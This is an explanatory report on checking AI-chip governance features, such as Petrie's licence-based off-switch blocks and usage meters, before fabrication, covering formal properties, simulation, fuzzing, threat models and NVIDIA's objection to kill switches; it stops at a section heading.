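# Verifying on-chip governance features of AI accelerators before fabrication

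## Governance features on AI chips and how a chip design is checked

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Thousands of small circuits on the chip do this arithmetic at once. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American company NVIDIA, whose H100 has 80 billion transistors. Companies that build the most capable AI models may use more than 100,000 such chips to train a single model.

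Regulators are interested in AI chips because they are easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect little else.

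A governance feature is a function built into a chip so that someone other than its user can learn about or limit its use. The two that matter most here are a usage meter, which counts the chip's work and produces a signed report of it, and an off switch, which stops the chip from computing on command or when authorisation runs out. A meter might help enforce rules like those in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. The off switch is meant to make a stolen or smuggled chip worthless, or to let a government halt computing that it considers dangerous.

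### An off switch made of thousands of small circuits

The most detailed public design for an off switch, in Ansari's judgement, is James Petrie's. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed to scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator, each of which controls some minor but indispensable piece of the chip's ordinary work. Every block goes through the same cycle on its own:

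1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance, meaning the amount of authorised work it has left, starts at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip passes it out to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a licence: a message valid for that nonce only and signed with the authoriser's private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its own wiring. If the licence is genuine and fits the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
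5. Each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The default state is therefore "off". Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline, whereas withholding the next licence works wherever the chip is.

The nonce prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Petrie makes it 128 bits long and estimates the chance that a new nonce repeats an already licensed one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion past licences. (The factors he lists, a thousand blocks on each of a million chips with two licences a day for five years, multiply to only 3.6 trillion, but the chance is negligible either way.) The calculation holds only if the generator is random, which Petrie concedes is hard to verify. He also sketches a block that needs no randomness. It joins a unique block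 number to a running count of licences, which it stores in antifuses, circuit elements that can be written once and never erased. Daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 antifuses.

A block can control something very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A chip with a few broken switches produces meaningless results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

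Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors. Nearly all of them are for checking the signature, based on a published compact circuit of about 9,000 gates with four transistors per gate. At 40,000 transistors each, ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Petrie bases these estimates on existing components and reports no prototype of the block. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is tight once designers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals have against electrical snooping and induced faults. Even if the blocks were twice as large, they would use only 1% of the H100's transistors, so the added protections matter less for chip area than for how much circuitry someone has to check.

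Redundancy protects against an attacker who must break the blocks one by one, but not against a mistake in their common design, which every copy would share. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip, including one with a different type of cryptography and one with none. He also suggests making different physical layouts from the same design code, though this would not help with an error in the code. On mistakes that shut down legitimate users, he writes only that chip designers can limit the risk with the techniques they already use for the many other ready-made blocks in a chip. Whether those techniques are good enough for this purpose has to be settled before anyone manufactures such a chip.

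### Other places to put the circuit

Ansari compares Petrie's scattered blocks with two alternatives. One is a separate "guarantee processor", which sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. Petrie proposed this too, with other colleagues, under the name FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). They recommended building it on an open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. A root of trust is a small circuit on which a chip's other security functions depend. A single enclosure is easier to harden than ten thousand exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

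The cheaper alternative is to reuse counters that accelerators already have. The H100 counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips so engineers can debug and tune their programs. A designer could add logic that compares one of these counts with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest choice against a determined opponent, since firmware can access the counters and they were not designed to resist tampering. He would use it for domestic rules and cooperative companies, and reserve the guarantee processor for international agreements.

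The choice of design also determines what must be checked. With scattered blocks, the circuit is small, but the check has to show that no useful path through a huge chip avoids it. A guarantee processor puts the checking in one place, but that includes a whole processor and its software. Reusing counters adds the least new circuitry but leaves the most inherited behaviour to check.

On-chip governance features are not close to production. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification, seven for enforcement) as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". He based the ratings on published work and ran no tests of his own. He rated cloud billing records, physical inspection and export controls as currently deployable. He put on-chip metering and hardware off switches under "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without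 a working prototype. He also cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

### What exists at the end of 2026

NVIDIA's closest product to an on-chip governance feature is Fleet Intelligence, a software monitoring service for data-centre operators. According to NVIDIA, a small program on the host computer streams readings from the chips to a cloud service. NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, describing it as optional, customer-installed and read-only. The company also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

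The service has since become less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, and that the service can estimate a chip's location from its readings and from network delays. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require all "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The company's stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

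Fleet Intelligence reports on usage, as the usage meter does, but the customer controls the computer it runs on. Someone with full control of that computer could in principle remove the program or feed it false readings. The program also cannot stop a chip from computing.

The Chip Security Act, sometimes mentioned alongside off switches, is about location. The bill as introduced in the US Congress would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms "that implement location verification" on the chips it covers. A summary in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for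 tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Act was then likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. In Eastland's account, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. None of these descriptions includes a mechanism for counting a chip's work or disabling the chip.

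### Firmware can change, circuits cannot

Petrie's first version of the off switch, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), needed no new hardware. It put the licence check into firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its internal controllers. A licence is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about eleven and a half days at a billion cycles a second. The firmware accepts a licence if the chip's identity matches, the serial number is higher than any used before, the number of cycles is sensible, and the signature is valid. It then records the serial number in protected memory, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance, counts the allowance down, and halts the chip at zero.

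Petrie guessed that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, compared with two to four years for a hardware solution. The manufacturer can also fix a firmware mistake by issuing a corrected version and raising a "ratchet", a counter on the chip that can only go up, so that the chip no longer loads the old version. Petrie notes that a chip can still run the faulty version forever if its owner never installs the update. An owner who benefits from the fault has good reason not to install it.

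Unlike firmware, circuits cannot be updated after the chip is made. The 2024 design kept the regulator's public key in firmware, but in 2025 Petrie moved it into the wiring to reduce the risk that someone would misconfigure it, by accident or on purpose. If the wrong key were wired in, every block would reject every genuine licence, the allowance would stay at zero, and no update could make the chip work. Designers sometimes include controls that let firmware bypass a faulty circuit, but on an off switch, such a control could also be used to disable the switch.

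### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification, a document in ordinary language and diagrams that sets out what the chip should do. Engineers turn it into RTL (register-transfer level), code that defines how the chip's stored values change at each clock cycle. For the allowance in one of Petrie's blocks, a first attempt might look like this:

```
at each clock cycle:
  if power-on reset:        allowance = 0
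  else if licence_valid:    allowance = allowance + amount
  else if operation_done:   allowance = allowance - 1
```

The lines follow the description closely but have at least two faults. A minor one is that the block does not count an operation that finishes in the same cycle in which a licence arrives. A serious one is that the block adds the licence's amount in every cycle in which the signal `licence_valid` is on. If the circuit that checks signatures keeps that signal on for a thousand cycles, one licence counts a thousand times, even though both circuits may work as their designers intended.

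Software does most of the remaining translation. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a gate netlist, a list of elementary logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs place the gates on the chip's surface and route the wires, which produces the layout, the exact shapes that the factory will print in each layer. At tape-out the design company sends the finished layout to the manufacturer, and some months later it receives silicon, the physical chips. The double-counting licence would pass through all these steps unchanged, because each step faithfully reproduces the RTL. Before tape-out, an engineer can repair it by editing a line and repeating the later steps. After tape-out, a repair requires new masks (the stencils for printing the layers) and another wait for the factory, and it doesn't fix chips already sold.

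Chip engineers call the search for such errors verification, which confusingly has two other meanings in AI governance. In Ansari's taxonomy, it means confirming that a developer or a country has told the truth about its computing. Security engineers use it to mean attestation, in which the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware version it runs. An outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Attestation can prove that a report comes from a particular chip, but if the chip's meter miscounts, the signature on the wrong number is still valid. Only verification in the chip engineer's sense addresses the miscount, and it has four main tools.

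Simulation runs the RTL as a program on ordinary computers. A testbench feeds it inputs and checks the outputs, often against a reference model, a simpler, separately written program that computes the right answer. A test that presents one licence for 100 operations and counts how many the design allows would expose the double counting, but only if the simulated `licence_valid` signal stays on too long, as the real one would.

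Coverage measures how much of the design, or of a list of situations, the tests have exercised. It could show that no test held the signal on for two cycles, but only if someone had put that situation on the list.

Emulation runs the design on special reconfigurable hardware, much faster than software simulation. This makes it practical to boot the real firmware and run long workloads before the chip is fabricated.

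Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for all inputs that the assumptions allow. The engineer writes an assertion, a statement about signals that must hold at every clock cycle, for instance that the allowance never rises twice for the same licence. In model checking, the automatic form of formal verification, a program searches all reachable states of the design for a violation and prints the sequence of events that leads to any it finds. For the lines above, it would find the two-cycle case at once, unless the engineer had assumed that `licence_valid` never lasts longer than one cycle. The proof would then succeed even though the fault was still in the design.

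## What a usage meter and an off switch must do

Policy aims for AI chips concern things that no signal on a chip represents, such as a training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists several aims that a guarantee processor could serve, including a cap on the total operations in a training run and a rule that computations of a certain size require an unexpired licence. A tool can only check statements about the chip's registers, which hold numbers, its wires, which are on or off, and its clock.

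Engineers usually get from an aim to a property that a tool can check by first writing a requirement in plain language. If the aim is that a stolen chip should be worthless, the requirement might be that the chip does no work beyond what the authoriser has licensed. The property might be that the controlled logic never runs while the allowance register holds zero. These three statements aren't equivalent. A thief who keeps the power on also keeps whatever allowance is left, and it can last indefinitely on an idle chip because Petrie's blocks subtract per operation rather than per hour. The stolen chip can therefore still be worth something even if the property holds at every clock cycle.

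### Petrie's rules as formulas

Petrie's four rules for the allowance (zero at power-on, up with a valid licence, down with each operation, halt at zero) can become properties once an engineer has named the signals:

- `power_on` is on while the chip is starting up.
- `work` is 1 in a cycle when the controlled logic performs an operation, and 0 otherwise.
- `enabled` is on when the block allows its logic to run.
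- `genuine` is on while the block holds a licence that the authoriser really signed for the block's current nonce.
- `credit` is 1 in a cycle when the block adds a licence's `amount` to the allowance, and 0 otherwise.
- `new_nonce` is on when the block draws a new nonce.

The formulas use temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus a few symbols for time. G means "at every cycle", X means "from the next cycle", and F means "now or at some later cycle". "A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or forever if B never happens. A prime marks a signal's value one cycle later, as in `allowance′`. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

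| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The allowance is zero at power-on | G (power_on → allowance′ = 0) |
| The block does no work at zero allowance | G (allowance = 0 → ¬work) |
| The allowance rises only with a genuine licence for the current nonce | G (allowance′ > allowance → genuine) |
| One licence counts once | G (credit → X (¬credit W new_nonce)) |
| Each operation costs exactly one, and nothing else changes the allowance | G (¬power_on → allowance′ = allowance + amount × credit − work) |
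| After a genuine licence, the block eventually permits work | G (genuine → F (enabled ∨ power_on)) |

Engineers mostly write such properties in SystemVerilog Assertions, the industry's standard notation. The first two rows become:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) power_on |=> allowance == 0);
assert property (@(posedge clk) allowance == 0 |-> !work);
```

The part in brackets makes the tool check once per clock cycle. The arrow `|=>` refers to the next cycle and `|->` to the same one.

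The third and fourth rows catch different faults. In the double-counting fault from the previous section, a genuine licence is present throughout, so the third property holds and only the fourth fails. The fourth property requires the block to stop accepting a nonce after using it, which a tool can check. The engineer has to assume that the random generator never produces the same nonce twice, because that depends on the statistical behaviour of a physical circuit.

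The checking code must also derive the signal `genuine` itself, using the authoriser's true public key, rather than take it from the block's own `licence_valid`. If someone wired the wrong key into the block, `licence_valid` would never turn on. A property that began "if `licence_valid`, then eventually …" would then hold only because its condition never occurs, and the check would miss the wiring error.

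The fifth row protects the user as well as the authoriser, since it prevents the allowance from draining while the chip is idle. It also rules out overflow. If the allowance is nearly full when another licence arrives, the sum may be too large for the register and wrap around to a small number, so the user can't do work they had permission to do. The formula in the table catches this because it uses ordinary whole numbers. A direct translation into SystemVerilog may miss it, because the language can calculate the assertion's sum at the same width as the register. Both sums then wrap around to the same number, and the assertion passes.

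### Safety and liveness

The first five rows are safety properties. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (Rogers, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety property as one that a design violates by reaching an undesirable state or going through an undesirable finite sequence of events. Every violation therefore occurs within a finite number of cycles, so a tool can print everything that led up to it.

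The last row is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can show that it fails, because a block that has not accepted a licence for a million cycles might still accept it in the next one. To show a violation, a tool has to find a loop of states that the design can repeat forever without enabling the logic.

An off switch needs both safety and liveness properties, because a faulty design can satisfy either kind alone. A block that ignores every licence and never lets anything run satisfies all five safety properties, while one whose output is permanently on satisfies the liveness property.

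The liveness formula in the table is still too weak. A block with some allowance left could discard a new licence unread and satisfy the formula, because its logic is already enabled. A better formula would require the block to eventually credit every genuine licence it has not yet credited.

"Eventually" also allows a longer delay than a customer running a data centre could accept. Engineers often replace it with a deadline, such as requiring the block to enable its logic within a million cycles of receiving the licence (one millisecond at 1 GHz). This makes the requirement a safety property, because if the logic is still disabled at the deadline, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. All 122 properties that Rogers and colleagues wrote for four open-source chip designs are safety properties, including one for a fault that could leave a processor stuck in its "decode" state.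 That property requires the processor to leave the state in the next cycle. It catches the hang, but it would also flag a design that had a good reason to stay there for two cycles.

### Counting every operation once

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a meter for AI models trained on many chips at once. Each chip's guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations that contributed to that chip's data. When the chip sends data to another chip, the log goes in front of the data.

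Within one chip, counting each operation exactly once means `count′ = count + n` at every cycle after start-up, where `n` is the number of operations that finished in that cycle. The checking code has to work out `n` for itself by watching the arithmetic circuits. If it borrows the signal that the meter adds up, the assertion compares the meter with itself. (Whether some work bypasses the arithmetic circuits being watched is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

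Counting each operation only once is harder when chips exchange data. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. They therefore give every chip its own entry in the log. When a chip receives data, it compares the incoming entries with its own and keeps the higher count for each source. Each entry has a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count, so a log with a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which they consider small next to the gigabytes these chips normally exchange.

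A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long result, so the log at the front can be out of date before the last of the data leaves. Petrie and Aarne would let the chip declare a somewhat higher count in advance and halt the transfer if the real count exceeds it. The property to verify is that `count ≤ declared` while a transfer is under way.

A count must also never decrease (`count′ ≥ count`). In theory this follows from counting exactly once, but a separate property can be checked without knowing `n`. It needs an exception for power-on. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the count returns to zero after a power cycle, but the meter also generates a new session identifier, so the new count cannot pass for a continuation of the old one. Rules about data, which lie outside the counter, stop the user from losing the old count on purpose. If the user saves a half-trained model, restarts the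 chip and reloads the model without its log, the meter treats the model as unexplained outside data. The user then has to show an auditor where it came from or wait, possibly for months. The circuit-level property for this design is therefore only that the count never falls unless the session identifier changes.

The last requirement is that the report is authentic, meaning that the chip signed it and it contains the meter's actual count, and fresh, meaning that the user cannot resubmit last month's low report. The regulator can ensure freshness by sending a random number that the chip must include in the signed message, much as a block in Petrie's off switch sends a nonce to the authoriser. A verifier can check that the message going into the signing circuit contains the right chip identity, session, random number and count, all from the same moment. The timing is easy to get wrong. Suppose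 that firmware reads a wide count in 32-bit pieces, starting with the upper one. If the lower piece rolls over from its maximum to zero between two reads, the firmware combines the old upper piece with the new lower one. A chip that has just finished its first 4.3 billion operations could then sign a report of zero.

### A correct counter that is too small

If a specification gives the usage meter a 64-bit register, the meter can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ before it wraps around to zero. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for a data-centre accelerator, reaches that limit in 18,447 seconds, or about 5.1 hours. Over a full day the chip performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations and the register wraps four times. A regulator who collects one report a day would see 1.26 × 10¹⁹, about 15% of the true figure.

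This design meets its specification, and the RTL adds correctly. A reference model written from the same specification would also use 64 bits and wrap in the same cycle, so comparing the two would not reveal the wraparound. Checking the property `count′ ≥ count` would reveal it, but only if someone thought to write that property.

Each additional 16 bits multiplies the time before a counter wraps by 65,536. An 80-bit counter wraps after about 38 years, which is longer than anyone will use the chip. The 12 bytes in Petrie and Aarne's log are 96 bits, enough for 2.5 million years at this rate. One chip doesn't need that much range, but a log may also have to hold totals for a group of chips. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes 84 bits, so an 80-bit counter couldn't hold it.

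The 64-bit counter would be good enough without a wider register if the regulator collected a report at least once every five hours and added up the differences. Alternatively, the counter could stop at its maximum and raise a flag, which would at least show that the count is too low. Which of these solutions is acceptable depends on how often the chip has to report, which probably won't be in its specification.

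### What counts as one operation

None of these formulas defines an operation. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications and about a billion additions. Accelerators normally perform a multiplication and the following addition as one fused step, so a meter could count either two billion operations or one billion. Some accelerators can also skip multiplications by zero. If an accelerator skips half of the steps, a meter that counts only the fused steps performed would show half a billion. Together, these two counting choices can change the total by a factor of four, enough to move a training run from 10²⁵ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

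A rule also has to specify whether operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers count equally, since a chip can do more 8-bit operations per second. If the rule covers only floating-point operations (those on numbers with a movable decimal point), the operations of a developer who switches to whole-number arithmetic may not count at all.

Aborted work, such as an operation that the chip repeats after an error or a training run that the developer abandons, also complicates metering. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their log can miss work that went into messages a chip never sent, such as failed attempts at generating training data. This may be fine for a regulator interested in what went into the final model, but not for one who wants to measure how much a developer computed.

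They also leave open how the meter gets its count. It could read the chip's performance counters, scan the programs the chip runs, or estimate from power consumption. These methods would give different counts for the same job. A performance counter might exclude operations on zeros that the chip skips, while a scan of the program includes them, and power consumption also depends on temperature and on the data. The requirement to count "exactly once" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a method.

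An operation in Petrie's off switch may not be arithmetic. If a block controls a switch that routes packets of data, its allowance is a number of packets. An authoriser who wants to license a certain amount of training would have to convert that amount into packets, and the user could try to arrange the computation so that it needs fewer of them.

### Assets and threats come first

In *AKER*, Restuccia, Meza and Kastner (2021) used a six-step process to derive and check properties for a circuit that controls which parts of a chip may access which areas of memory. They wrote down a threat model (who might attack, and what the attacker controls), looked for potential weaknesses, stated requirements in plain language, turned these into properties, identified the assets (here the signals to protect) and ran the checks. To find potential weaknesses, they searched a public catalogue of common hardware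 and software flaws and found 17 types relevant to a single copy of their circuit.

Their circuit resembles an off switch in that, after a reset, it blocks every request until a trusted controller has configured it. In the threat model, the component behind the circuit is hostile, but the controller and the chip's internal network are trustworthy. The check would therefore not cover an attack through the controller or the network.

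The assets to protect in an off switch would include the allowance, the current nonce, the authoriser's public key and the wire that enables the logic. A meter adds the count, the session identifier and a private key. The attacker is the chip's owner, who controls everything that enters or leaves the block. Petrie's blocks hold no secrets because checking a licence takes only the public key, but a meter has to sign its counts, and anyone who extracts its private key can sign any count.

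A threat model can add requirements that the rules for normal operation don't suggest. Petrie expects attackers to try glitching, which means using a voltage spike or a laser to make a circuit briefly give the wrong value. If a single wire carries "licence valid", one glitch may be enough to turn it on. The design could still satisfy every formula in the table, because the formulas describe a chip that nobody is disturbing. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, deals with this in its start-up code. The code represents true and false with the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit cannot turn false into true. Such code looks needlessly complicated to someone who doesn't know the threat model.

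The missing requirement may also be mundane. Petrie's four rules put no ceiling on the allowance, so an owner who intends to break the rules next year could collect licences now and save them up, as long as the authoriser keeps issuing them and the chip stays powered. The block would behave as specified, and a tester wouldn't see a wrong output because the reference model has no ceiling either. The list of situations to cover wouldn't include "allowance above the ceiling", and a model checker proves only the properties it is given. All of the later methods start from the list of requirements, so they miss anything that isn't on it unless someone happens to notice the gap.

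MacDonald and colleagues describe a real case in Caliptra, another open-source root of trust. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the right to issue them, which let an attacker disrupt the service or gain access to memory. This behaviour was a fault only because it broke a rule about who may do what; it didn't cause a crash or corrupt data. They studied 34 known security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, and 15 were of related kinds, such as missing permission checks and faulty signature checks. Although these bugs were in firmware, they are relevant to an off switch because it consists largely of permission and signature checks.

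Designers probably rarely have a complete list to start from. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) noted that engineers often develop hardware from an English document describing the intent, without a mathematical definition of what the design should do. Two teams can then read the same document and write different properties. Rogers and colleagues checked a chip design with 31 known bugs, using the same proof tool as an earlier team but their own properties. They caught 19 of the bugs, compared with 15 for the earlier team, but missed at least one that the earlier team had caught. They had the advantage of knowing what the bugs were. They warn anyone writing properties for a new design that the absence of violations doesn't show that a property is sound, and that deciding when to stop takes judgement and review by several people.

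Software can help with parts of the list. *Toward Automated Potential Primary Asset Identification in Verilog Designs* (2025) describes a method for finding likely assets in a design's code. Such a method can find an allowance register that is missing from the list, but it can't detect that the design lacks a ceiling. A list of threats is also never complete. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues describe existing defences for AI accelerators as fixes for individual known attacks, and say a new kind of attack can easily get around them. They also found no standard platform for checking the security of these chips, so the designers of a meter or off switch would have to assemble much of the list themselves.

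### NVIDIA's objection

The main worry so far has been that someone gets more computing than they should, but NVIDIA worries that someone could lose computing they should have. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that kill switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It says good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and that a switch in the hardware would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, and in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

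NVIDIA sells these chips and has an interest in avoiding such rules. Much of its argument is about secret backdoors, whereas Petrie's design is public. But it is right about permanence. If an error in an off switch's circuits makes it wrongly disable a chip, nobody can repair those circuits.

Wrongful disabling is arguably a failure like any other, which designers can specify and test for. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to prevent legitimate use. Two properties in the table already serve this goal: the allowance falls only while the chip is doing work, and a genuine licence eventually enables the logic. To be useful against an attacker, the second property must hold whatever else the block receives. Otherwise someone could flood the block with fake licences so that the signature checker never gets to the real one.

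Availability is easy to leave out of a chip's security objectives. It was missing from those of all three root-of-trust projects that MacDonald and colleagues examined, so they added it. Two of those projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are ones that Petrie and his co-authors recommend as a basis for the guarantee processor. A team that reused the projects' threat models unchanged could check every objective in them without checking whether the chip can lock out its owner.

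Availability can also conflict with other protections. Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset the allowance when they detect a glitch. A harmless dip in the power supply might trigger one, and the legitimate user would lose the remaining allowance. The accounting formula would need an exception for this case, and the exception is itself a way to disable a chip. For some uses, Petrie and Aarne say the guarantee processor's enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator when it detects tampering. They ask for false alarms to be "rare" but give no number, so the requirement can't be tested.

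Each block's failure rate would have to be very low, because in Petrie's design one faulty block can spoil the chip's results. The thousands of blocks that make the switch hard to defeat therefore also make a failure more likely. If a chip with ten thousand blocks is allowed one wrongful stop in five years, each block can fail only once in 50,000 years on average. Even at that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 55 wrongful stops a day. Nobody has published a prototype, so it is unknown whether real blocks would do better or worse.

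The reply does not address a larger part of NVIDIA's objection. Proving that a genuine licence enables the chip does not ensure that a licence will arrive. No message in Petrie's design can turn a chip off, so a hacker who stole the authoriser's key could only turn chips on. But destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it, and cutting the connection to the authoriser would stop them once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and satellite links or physical delivery in an emergency. These safeguards are outside the circuit, so checking the RTL cannot verify them.

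The authoriser may also withhold licences on purpose, as the switch is designed to allow. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage over their computing. One proposal is to require approval from several governments, so that none can act alone. But if a licence needs signatures from three out of five parties, any three that refuse or fail to answer can stop every chip. Ansari lists how to deal with an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

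Petrie and colleagues suggest a softer fallback for the guarantee processor, in which a chip could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules. These rules might limit only how many chips can work together. The fallback was intended to protect against overly strict rules rather than outages, but it would also let both customers and thieves keep some use of the chips if the authoriser disappeared.

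## What simulation shows and how much of a chip it can run

A simulator computes, one clock cycle at a time, what every register on the chip will hold next. An engineer can send the simulated design a licence, watch the allowance change, and look at any wire in any cycle. A passing test shows only that the design behaved correctly for those inputs during those cycles. Attackers trying to defeat an off switch will look for inputs that nobody tested. Simulating a licence's full term may also be impractical, because licences may last for days and a software simulator can need weeks to cover one second of a large chip's operation.

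### A test of one security block

A simple test of one of Petrie's security blocks might go like this:

```
power on the block
read the nonce that the block sends out
sign a licence for that nonce and 100 operations
send the licence
ask the controlled logic for 150 operations
check that it performs 100 and then stops
send the same licence again
check that it still performs none
```

In the testbench, a driver turns a command such as "send the licence" into the right values on the right wires in the right cycles. Monitors record events on the wires, such as an operation finishing in cycle 4,210. The reference model receives the same events and computes what the allowance should be, and a scoreboard compares the result with what the monitors recorded.

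Assertions check the properties from the previous section in every cycle of the simulation. If the block counted one licence a thousand times, the scoreboard would show that the logic performed all 150 operations, and the engineer would have to work backwards to find out why. The assertion that one licence counts only once would fail in the cycle where the allowance rose a second time.

The testbench also needs a private key that matches the public key hardwired into the block. The authoriser is unlikely to give its real private key to a verification team, so the team would probably simulate with a test key pair and swap in the real public key before tape-out. None of the simulated licences would then test the real key. To catch a mistake in the swap, the authoriser could use its real private key to sign a few licences for nonces agreed in advance, and the team could force the simulated random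 generator to produce those nonces.

The test above is a directed test, in which an engineer chooses every input. In constrained-random testing, the engineer only sets limits and a program draws the values. For example, the program might pick an amount between 1 and 1,000, wait 0 to 50 cycles before the next licence, and spoil one signature in five. It records the starting value of its random number generator so that anyone can repeat a failing test exactly.

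Random tests are good at finding coincidences nobody thought of. The sample RTL in the first section failed to count an operation that finished in the same cycle that a licence arrived. If an operation finishes every tenth cycle, about one random licence in ten will arrive in such a cycle, and the block's allowance will then be one higher than the reference model's. A few dozen random tests would almost certainly reveal this bug.

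### One wrong nonce in four billion

Random tests are poor at finding faults that appear only for rare values. Suppose a designer means to compare all 128 bits of the nonce in a licence with the block's current nonce, but the code mistakenly compares only the lowest 32. Every test with a genuine licence still passes. But an owner whose ten thousand blocks each received a daily licence for 100 days has a million old licences. If all the blocks use the same key, about one new nonce in 4,300 would match an old licence in the lowest 32 bits, and the block would accept that licence.

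A random test for this fault sends the block a properly signed licence for a random nonce, and the block should refuse it. The block wrongly accepts the licence only if all 32 compared bits happen to match, a chance of 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 tests a second, the first wrong acceptance takes about 50 days on average, with a 5% chance of taking more than 149 days.

An engineer who has thought about how a comparison can go wrong would instead flip one bit in a copy of the current nonce, sign a licence for the result and send it. If the block ignores that bit, it accepts the licence, and a single test has found the fault. The engineer doesn't know which bits the block ignores, but flipping each of the 128 in turn takes only an eighth of a second at the same speed.

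Fuzzing automates part of this. A fuzzer starts with inputs that work and mutates them by flipping a bit, repeating a message or cutting one short. When a mutated input makes the design do something new, the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. A fuzzer that flips one random bit in the nonce of a genuine licence would hit one of the 96 ignored bits three times out of four.

However, the fuzzer has to flip the bit before the testbench signs the licence. If it changes a signed licence, the signature no longer matches, and the block rejects the message for that reason alone. The test then passes without reaching the faulty comparison. More fuzzing is unlikely to help, because a signature with one wrong bit fails in the same way as one with every bit wrong, so the fuzzer gets no feedback on whether it is closer to a valid signature.

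*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called LLM4DV, in which a language model is given the behaviours that the tests have not yet reached and writes new inputs to reach them. This could help with the nonce fault only if "a licence that is wrong in one bit" was on the list of behaviours to reach.

### Simulations of a kill switch and a configuration port

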